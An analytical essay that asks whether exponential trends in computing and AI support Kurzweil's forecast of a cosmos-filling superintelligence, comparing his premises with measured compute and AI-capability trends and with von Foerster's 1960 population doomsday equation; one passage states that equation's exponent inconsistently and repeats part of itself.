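# Whether exponential growth trends justify predictions of a superintelligence that expands across the cosmos

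## The forecast and the premises it needs

The technological singularity is a supposed future period in which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast and too deep for people to foresee or follow. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and Google researcher who has argued since the 1980s that growth in computing leads to machines as intelligent as people. He predicts that these machines will be followed by superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and finally by a universe in which most matter is used for thought. The first half of this forecast is now commonly discussed in the AI industry. In July 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both said that the singularity had arrived. The second half gets much less attention and would require much more than faster chips.

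### Six epochs and two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs of information processing. In the first, physics and chemistry, atoms carry the information. DNA carries it in the second, brains in the third, and human technology in the fourth, where he places the present. The singularity begins in the fifth, when technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, which he titles "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence that began on Earth spreads outward and rearranges matter and energy so that they compute as well as physics allows. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before to build the next. For example, evolution produced brains, which then built computers.

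Kurzweil means the sixth epoch literally. He expects the expansion to approach the speed of light soon after it starts, and he thinks the time needed to fill the universe depends on whether that speed is an absolute limit, which he doubts. He sets no date for the expansion. But he had already written in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the capacity of nearby matter and energy to hold intelligence would become a constraint "within a couple of centuries", so he does not leave the expansion to the remote future.

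Kurzweil sets two dates, 2029 and 2045. He predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that human judges who exchange text messages with a machine and with people cannot tell which is which. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger version of this prediction, in which AI by that year can "do everything that any human being can do". He expects the singularity in 2045. In the question-and-answer text for *The Singularity Is Near*, he explains that he chose this date because the machine intelligence people create in that year will be a billion times all human intelligence today.

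AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the arithmetic behind that figure in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends about a billion times that sum, a trillion dollars, on computing each year. Each year's new hardware therefore adds roughly 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶, and the same spending adds the equivalent of a billion humanities a year. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 by choosing the second of these thresholds, because he thinks the first is not yet a deep enough change. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why adding a billion humanities a year would be disruptive but adding one would not.

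In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps both dates and the six epochs, and now describes the sixth as the conversion of ordinary matter into "computronium", matter that computes at the greatest possible density. Other parts of the forecast have changed slightly. In 2005 he wrote that the price-performance of information technology doubled "about every year", but he now says that for computing it doubles about every sixteen months. He now predicts that in 2045 the human mind will be extended "many millions-fold".

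A larger change is in how Kurzweil expects better hardware to lead to intelligence. In 2005 he expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out its principles of operation, and have software models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. In the 2024 book he credits neural networks instead. These are programs, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learn from examples. Researchers had known of them since the 1950s but lacked the computing power to make large ones work. Kurzweil changed his explanation of how human-level AI would come about but kept the same date for it. This may be a sign that the trend matters more than the mechanism, as he believes, or that the date never depended on the explanation.

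### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that technological evolution speeds up exponentially because each advance helps produce the next, a principle he calls the law of accelerating returns. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers speed up design. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and the extra money raises the growth rate itself. By his count, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

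He also applies the law to progress in general, whose pace he believes doubles every decade. After a century, progress would be about a thousand times faster. Adding up each year's progress gives his much-quoted claim that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000 (about 15,000, if the doubling is smooth). He measures this progress in "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach, which are far harder to count than calculations per dollar.

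The obvious objection is that exponential growth runs out of room, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil agrees that growth in each technology starts slowly, steepens and then levels off, but he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. In his account, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth method of computing to show exponential growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Exponential growth in computing can thus outlast any one technology, but only if a successor is ready every time.

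He also gives a small mathematical model, in which V is computing power per dollar and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. He then adds spending, N, which grows exponentially and independently, and lets W grow at a rate proportional to N × V. The percentage growth rate of W then rises exponentially as well, which produces what he calls a double exponential. (The final formula in the essay contains a slip. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential, though his starting equations do yield one.) The curve he fits to twentieth-century machines has a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

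The law's scope has narrowed over time. The 2001 version covered "all of technology" and any other evolutionary process, while the 2024 version covers "information technologies like computing". In the 2005 question-and-answer text, Kurzweil links information technology to the rest of technology by claiming that everything of importance will eventually become an information technology, because molecular-scale manufacturing will let cheap table-top machines make almost anything from a design file and raw materials. He expected those machines in the 2020s. They matter a great deal to the later stages of the forecast, because a law about the price of calculation has no direct bearing on how fast anyone can build a factory.

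### Exponentials, S-curves and hyperbolas

The argument depends on differences between kinds of growth, though people call almost any growth that looks fast "exponential". Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the doubling time stays the same. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Super-exponential growth has a percentage rate that keeps rising, so it eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth whose curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

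One equation covers most of these cases:

rate of improvement = k × (capability)^r

Here k is a constant and r is the growth exponent. When r is 1, the rate of improvement rises in proportion to capability, and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, the rate rises less than proportionally, so the percentage growth rate falls. When r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve needs an extra term that slows growth as capability nears the ceiling.

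In the table, all three quantities start at 1. The exponential doubles every ten years, the S-curve has a ceiling of 50, and the hyperbola (with r = 2) becomes infinite in year 60.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 40 | 16 | 13.1 | 3 |
| 50 | 32 | 21.0 | 6 |
| 59 | 60 | 29.0 | 60 |
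| 60 | 64 | 29.8 | infinite |
| 80 | 256 | 43.0 | no value |

For the first thirty years, an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell the exponential from the S-curve. The hyperbola stays below the other two for half a century and then passes both. Its first doubling takes 30 years, the next 15, and the next seven and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit within 60 years. The date at which a model's quantity becomes infinite is called its finite-time singularity. The singularity is a property of the equation, and real growth would stop following the equation before that date.

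Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential, which grows faster than an exponential but has a finite value on every date, so his singularity is not a mathematical one. He illustrates the term with a graph of 1/x, which goes to infinity, but adds that real growth rates will stay finite and will only look vertical to people without enhanced minds. In 2024 he called the term a metaphor. The year 2045 is therefore not a special point on his curve, whereas in a hyperbolic model the equation determines the date of the singularity if r is above 1.

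### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Kurzweil traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of computing, and credits him with a sentence about "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote that sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs "could not continue" as people know them. He does not report who said what, and he does not mention intelligent machines in the passage.

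I. J. Good, a British mathematician, brought machines into the forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Kurzweil's quotation omits that condition. Good's passage doesn't rely on a trend, and its one factual premise is that an intelligent machine could design machines.

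Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, joined the two ideas and made "singularity" the usual word. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that creating greater-than-human intelligence would cause the change, and he expected this within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. He noted that von Neumann, in Ulam's anecdote, seems to have had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

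### Six premises

Stated as an argument, the forecast that exponential trends lead to a superintelligence spreading across the cosmos has six premises.

1. **The trends continue.** Computing power per dollar, and related measures of AI progress, keep growing at something like their past rates for as long as the forecast needs them to.
2. **They produce human-level AI.** More computing, with whatever software it makes possible, gives machines the full range of human intellectual ability.
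3. **AI speeds up its own improvement far past that level.** Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, whose first project is to make themselves more intelligent still.
4. **This turns into rapid physical growth.** Better thinking becomes more factories, more energy and more machines, quickly enough to matter. Kurzweil relies on molecular manufacturing here; Musk's 2026 plan for space-based AI relies on rockets and solar power.
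5. **Expansion between stars is feasible.** Machines can cross interstellar distances, survive the trip and build on arrival.
6. **Some agent with that power chooses to expand.** The agent might be an AI system, a government, a company or a merged human-machine civilisation. One is enough, if nobody stops it.

A trend line is directly relevant only to the first premise, and it isn't enough to establish even that. The table shows how long an S-curve can look like an exponential, so the premise also needs some reason to expect the next technology to arrive on time.

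A trend gives partial support to the second premise. A graph of calculations per dollar doesn't show how much calculation would match a human brain, so Kurzweil has to estimate it. He arrives at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by assuming a hundred billion neurons with a thousand connections each, and 200 calculations per second per connection. Because the growth is exponential, an error of a factor of ten in that estimate would move the predicted date by only a few years. An error about whether raw calculation is what matters would be more serious. Kurzweil says that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. His case for the software rests on exponential growth in brain scanning, but AI Impacts points out that he never compares the speed of that progress with the speed of hardware progress. Trends in what AI systems can do would be better evidence than trends in chips, since they don't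 require an estimate of how much calculation a given ability needs.

Premise 3 is about what happens when machines take over the research. The historical data do not cover this, because until recently people did nearly all the research behind the curves. The outcome depends on how hard the next improvement is to find compared with the extra research capacity the last one provided, that is, on whether r is above or below 1. Growth models, economic data and experiments on AI systems that do research all bear on this question.

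The remaining three premises concern subjects other than computing. Premise 4 is about how fast mines, power stations and robots can multiply. Premise 5 is about physics and engineering, and there have been no interstellar voyages from which to extrapolate a trend. Premise 6 is about motives and who is in control. Kurzweil argued for it in 2001 in one sentence, saying that once intelligence has saturated its surroundings, it "has no other way to continue to evolve but to expand outwardly". That assumes an agent that wants to keep growing. An agent might want other things, or a rival or a law could hold it back, and we can't tell from graphs of past progress which of these would happen. Astronomy offers an indirect check on premises 5 and 6 together, because if both were easy to satisfy, an older civilisation might already have left visible traces.

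The chance that all six premises hold can be low even if each one is likely. If a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming that those before it hold, the whole chain has a 26 per cent chance. At 90 per cent each, it has a 53 per cent chance. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and they apply only to this route. If superintelligence could arrive without premise 1, the forecast's total probability would be higher.

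### The trend and the feedback loop

Kurzweil combines two distinct arguments. The argument from trends extrapolates a measured trend past human level to predict dates. Good's argument from feedback holds that once machines can do the work of improving machines, improvement accelerates, regardless of the earlier trend.

If progress in chips stopped tomorrow, the argument from trends would be seriously weakened, but the feedback argument might not be. If existing hardware is enough to run a capable AI researcher, that researcher could go on finding better software. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, took roughly this position. It expected an intelligence explosion but suspected that AI was mainly a software problem needing new insight, and "not a hardware problem that will fall to Moore's Law". It also said that it did not know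 when the explosion would happen, which the feedback argument alone cannot predict. Conversely, computing could go on doubling for decades, and AI could become as good as the best human researchers, without an intelligence explosion if each further improvement were sufficiently harder than the last.

The two arguments can even conflict, as Yudkowsky observed in 2007. Kurzweil extends the same curve past the arrival of self-improving machines because he thinks human minds would eventually become too slow to keep the acceleration going, and handing the work to machines "will enable the trend to continue". In Good's argument, self-improvement instead breaks the trend, because the research is now done by something faster and cleverer than the people who produced the earlier data. A forecaster who relies on Good's loop therefore cannot consistently use Kurzweil's curve to predict the years after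 human-level AI, including 2045.

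## What the measured trends in computing and AI show

The argument from trends starts with computer hardware, which has the longest records. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1975, and the number of calculations a computer performs per joule of energy doubled about every 19 months from the 1950s. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh cites both figures in his essay *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He accepts the trends but doubts that machine intelligence will show the same runaway growth.

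### What a dollar of computing buys

Kurzweil's dates depend on calculations per dollar, so price is the most important hardware series. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. At that rate, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 10²⁴ over the 74 years, but the entire vertical axis of his chart covers a factor of only 10¹⁶. The figure fits the chart if it means that a dollar bought 53 per cent more computing each year, which gives a doubling time of about twenty months.

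AI chips have improved at almost the same rate. *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. It hardly moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the average could change considerably after the next generation of chips.

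These rates conflict with Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity. His forecast assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking and that computing per dollar grows a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. At 49 per cent a year, that gain takes 52 years, so even if computing reached his early-2030s threshold on time, it would not reach the next one until the 2080s. Better software could bring powerful AI much sooner, but then hardware prices would be of little use in predicting the date.

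### Compute, money and software

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model, has risen much faster than price-performance. For the leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI gives a range of four to six), or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Companies achieved this by using more chips, training for longer and buying better chips.

Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Compute grows about fivefold a year, which is about 2.3 doublings. Higher spending supplies about 1.8 of those doublings and cheaper computing about 0.6. These figures don't add up exactly because they cover slightly different periods. The growth in spending has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a page from 2024, put the growth in training costs at two- to threefold a year over the previous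 eight years.

Spending can't keep growing at that rate until 2045. The cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $525 billion in five years, and after ten years it would exceed the world economy's annual output. Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will need a rapidly rising share of all AI chips, which can't last either. Epoch AI expects its trends to continue through 2030, fifteen years before Kurzweil's date.

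Software progress is harder to measure. Researchers usually measure how much less compute a newer method needs to get the same result, and call the improvement algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the gains in language models were equivalent to doubling the available compute every 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. If that is right, higher spending accounts for a little under half of the combined growth from money, chips and software.

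But the threefold estimate is uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a figure twenty times higher for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Thompson finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but adds that many advances on difficult benchmarks required more expensive models.

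### What AI systems can do

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes 50 per cent of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the AI system works on them, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

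METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks and newer models, put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

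A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and a 3.6-month one multiplies it by ten. This is a clear acceleration, but it may have been a single step up rather than a continuing one, because 3.6 months is no shorter than the 89 days METR had estimated in January. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of compute spending. By November, growth showed no sign of returning to the old rate.

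The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the January task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, illustrates the resulting spread with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

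Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR chooses tasks with clear instructions that a computer can mark, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most jobs are messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from another index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

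Other measures of AI progress have sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose by 6 points a year until September 2024 and has risen by 14 a year since. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared that month. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar speed-up in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

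The newest and steepest break is in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had released for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. AI systems that help to build their successors could produce such a break, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fall will slow when that backlog runs out. Nine months of data can't settle which explanation is right, and testing how well AI systems do research is a more direct way to find out. Kaplan (2026),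 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains in coding and science.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1940–2014 | 1.53× | 20 months | – |
| AI chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49× | 20 months | in spurts |
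| AI computing power sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | slowed from about 6× |
| Cost of training a leading model | latest | 3.5× | 7 months | up from 2–3× |
| Training compute | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | steady |
| Time horizon, original estimate | 2019–2025 | 3.3× | 7 months | – |
| Time horizon, latest estimate | to November 2026 | 10× | 3.6 months | sped up |

Kurzweil based his forecast on the slowest of these series. The faster ones also depend on budgets, research effort and the choice of test.

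### The choice of scale

Over the same two years, the Epoch index rose in a straight line while the time horizon rose exponentially, although both measure much the same models. Walsh argued in 2016 that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on how we measure it. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up means multiplying by a fixed number. Nobody has shown that either a linear or a logarithmic scale is the natural one for intelligence.

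*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, as finishing places rank runners in a race. The scores would then show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so nobody could use them to tell whether progress is accelerating.

This objection applies less to the time horizon, which has a real unit, hours of human work. But multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,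 though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early exponential growth came from progress through this easier range.

None of this affects the hardware series, since dollars, joules and transistors can be counted directly. It does affect Kurzweil's description of 2045 as the year people create a billion times all human intelligence, because he treats the number of calculations as a measure of intelligence. If a thousandfold increase in calculation adds a fixed amount of ability, as the straight line on the Epoch index might suggest, a billionfold increase adds three times that amount.

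### Why a good fit can't reveal the ceiling

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period, so that after n periods it is 2ⁿ. Compare it with an S-curve that has the same start, almost the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of one million:

S-curve value = 2ⁿ ÷ (1 + (2ⁿ − 1) ÷ 1,000,000)

After ten doublings the exponential has reached 1,024 and the S-curve 1,023, a difference of 0.1 per cent. After fifteen, the gap is 3 per cent. After twenty, the S-curve is at 512,000, less than half the exponential's 1,049,000, and after twenty-five the exponential is 35 times higher. If the ceiling were ten million instead of a million, the difference after ten doublings would be only 0.01 per cent. No measurement of AI ability comes close to that precision, so a forecaster with excellent data from ten doublings could not tell whether the ceiling is a million, ten million or absent. With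 a 3.6-month doubling time, the twentieth doubling comes three years after the tenth.

METR gives two reasons for preferring an exponential to an S-curve for its data. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, and when researchers fit an S-curve using only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. The second reason is better, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits the data as well as an exponential does, so researchers can't tell from the data which is right.

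This is as much a problem for sceptics as for Kurzweil. The science writer Adam Becker argues that all exponential trends end, but that doesn't tell us when they will end, and AI could still become superintelligent if progress levelled off far above human ability.

### Milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

Kurzweil also supports his law with charts of great events, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. Critics charge that he chose the events, and the technologies he treats as typical, because they fit the trend. The complaint about technologies has some force, since computing is an unusually favourable example and passenger jets fly no faster than in the 1960s. Even within computing, the result depends on the measure used. A chart of single-processor speed would have flattened in the 2000s.

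Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, examined the event charts in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (*Journal of Big History*, 2018). He reports that the source of one chart "remains entirely obscure". Another uses 27 milestones chosen by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, ranging from the Milky Way to the internet and the human genome. A single milestone covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Combining events like this gives whoever makes the list a lot of control over the gaps between milestones.

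Modis draws the opposite conclusion from his own list. He argues that growth in nature follows S-curves because it meets competition and limits, and that the acceleration in his milestones is the lower half of such a curve. If so, the pace of change should peak around now and then decline. His argument gives a good reason to expect some ceiling, but his estimate of the timing is much weaker, because data from before a slowdown are almost no help in predicting when it will come.

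Korotayev turned the gaps into a rate of milestones per year and found that Kurzweil had the wrong kind of curve. The rate follows a hyperbola almost perfectly:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

Korotayev then did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who worked independently of Modis and used different sources. Only one event has about the same name and date in both lists, yet Panov's list gives nearly the same equation, with a singularity in 2027. Korotayev takes the agreement as evidence of a real regularity in the history of life and society. He interprets the singularity date as a turning point after which the pace of change slows, and doesn't expect an explosion.

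The agreement has a simpler explanation. In Korotayev's equation, the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time left until the final date. Looking back from the present, each tenfold stretch of time therefore holds about three milestones, whether it runs from 100 to 1,000 years ago or from 100 million to a billion. Anyone who knows the recent past in finer detail than the distant past might produce a list like that, and two people who did so would agree without sharing a source. The equation also fits poorly after the lists end. It implies about three milestones from 2000 to 2026, each on a par with agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. Advanced AI may be one, but the others are hard to name.

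### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites his 2005 book for the resulting pattern, "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before. The shift from faster single chips to large numbers of AI chips working in parallel is a good test of his claim, because most of the shift happened after he made it.

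Until the early 2000s, each new generation of processor ran the same program faster. When those gains slowed, engineers split the work among many processors. Nordhaus judged that parallel machines, cloud computing and better software had made up for the slowdown in many applications, and the speed of the fastest supercomputers grew by 82 per cent a year from 2007 to 2016. Neural networks suited this approach because their training consists largely of simple arithmetic that thousands of chips can do at once. Kurzweil was right that another approach would take over, although in 2001 he expected it to be three-dimensional circuits.

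However, parallel computing works differently from the technologies it succeeded. Adding a second identical chip doubles both the number of calculations and the bill, so it doesn't make each calculation cheaper as a faster chip at the same price would. Parallel computing has kept training compute growing fivefold a year mainly because companies have spent more. The price of calculation has kept falling at about its old rate, rather than at the faster rate that Kurzweil's cascade requires.

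He has a better case in software. Reasoning models gave AI developers a new way to improve their systems, and the Epoch index then rose more than twice as fast as before. That looks like a steeper curve taking over from a shallower one. But nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that the change came separately at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once and then stayed about constant. This pattern suggests that each company gained once from adopting the same new method, rather than starting a process that keeps feeding on itself. If reinforcement learning runs short of money or room to improve, the trend will need another successor, and we can't infer from the earlier transitions whether one will be ready.

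## How past extrapolations turned out

Many old extrapolations have reached their target dates, so readers can compare them with what happened. The best-known one reached its date on Friday 13 November 2026.

### An infinite population

In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth because animals compete for food. The three researchers argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population develops better technology, which supports a still larger population, so the percentage growth rate rises as the population grows.

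They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.990

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in 1960, fitted a hyperbola with a growth exponent of about 2 to estimates of world population. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. The paper calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation, with the evidence of his own day, to predict the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own prediction extrapolated "only 4 percent" beyond the last observation. That is true in calendar years, but the population had to grow from under three billion to infinity in those 68 years.

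The choice of 13 November was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculated date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper gives the date an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, a range of 2021 to 2032.

The table compares the equation with the actual population, in billions.

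| Year | Equation | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | – |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that this forecast began to lose accuracy only around 1993. But the growth rate had diverged from the forecast much earlier. Real population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and had fallen to about 1.3 per cent by 2000, when the equation required 3.7 per cent. The equation's totals had started too low and did not overtake the real population until the mid-1990s, so a forecaster who checked only the totals would have noticed the failure about twenty-five years late.

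The equation failed because fertility fell. For most of history, extra food and income allowed more children to survive, and the larger population then produced more. In the twentieth century, families in one country after another had fewer children as their incomes rose. The world average fell from about five children per woman in 1960 to a little over two. Output kept rising, but it no longer led to as much population growth. The prediction that technology would keep the world mostly fed was correct, as DeGeurin (2026) points out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Many governments now worry about too few births.

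Later researchers have also narrowed the period that the hyperbola fits. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data up to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, with a singularity in 2030. The data depart from that curve in the twenty-first century, and Yakovenko's revised formula replaces the singularity with a population peak. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, date the departure to around 1970 and warn that the older equations fit only limited stretches of history. They use their own equation to explore a scenario in which the population halves by 2064, assuming that the Earth can support only two billion people and that this limit takes effect today. Their equation fits twelve thousand years of data only because they change its main parameter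 from one period to the next, so the good fit is little reason to trust the scenario.

The population equation failed because its figure for 2020, when it was still giving finite answers, was too high by a factor of 3.4. Its prediction of an infinite population was not itself the failure. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) shows that the infinity comes from treating growth as perfectly continuous. If the same model advances in steps, as generations do, the population is finite on every date.

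The authors may not have believed their forecast. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* took it at face value and credited von Foerster with "earnest and scholarly equations". As the date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), published in *Science*, reviewed the model's successes and eventual failure. Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that Birchenall had overlooked the humour. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster and says von Foerster expected some social, biological or ecological limit to intervene. On Rocha's reading, von Foerster wanted to show that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself, and to persuade people to act before scarcity forced them to.

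The paper partly supports Rocha. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children. But von Foerster and his colleagues thought such control would be extraordinarily difficult, and the measures they mention are laws and heavy taxes. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. The average family worldwide is now nearly the size the paper recommended, mostly without the controls the paper treated as necessary.

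### Thousands of forecasts about cost

One dramatic failure is weak evidence about extrapolation in general, because people remember the failures. Hindcasting is a fairer test. Researchers take a long record, hide the data after a certain year, forecast the hidden data from the rest, and measure the error. They repeat this for every possible starting year and for many technologies.

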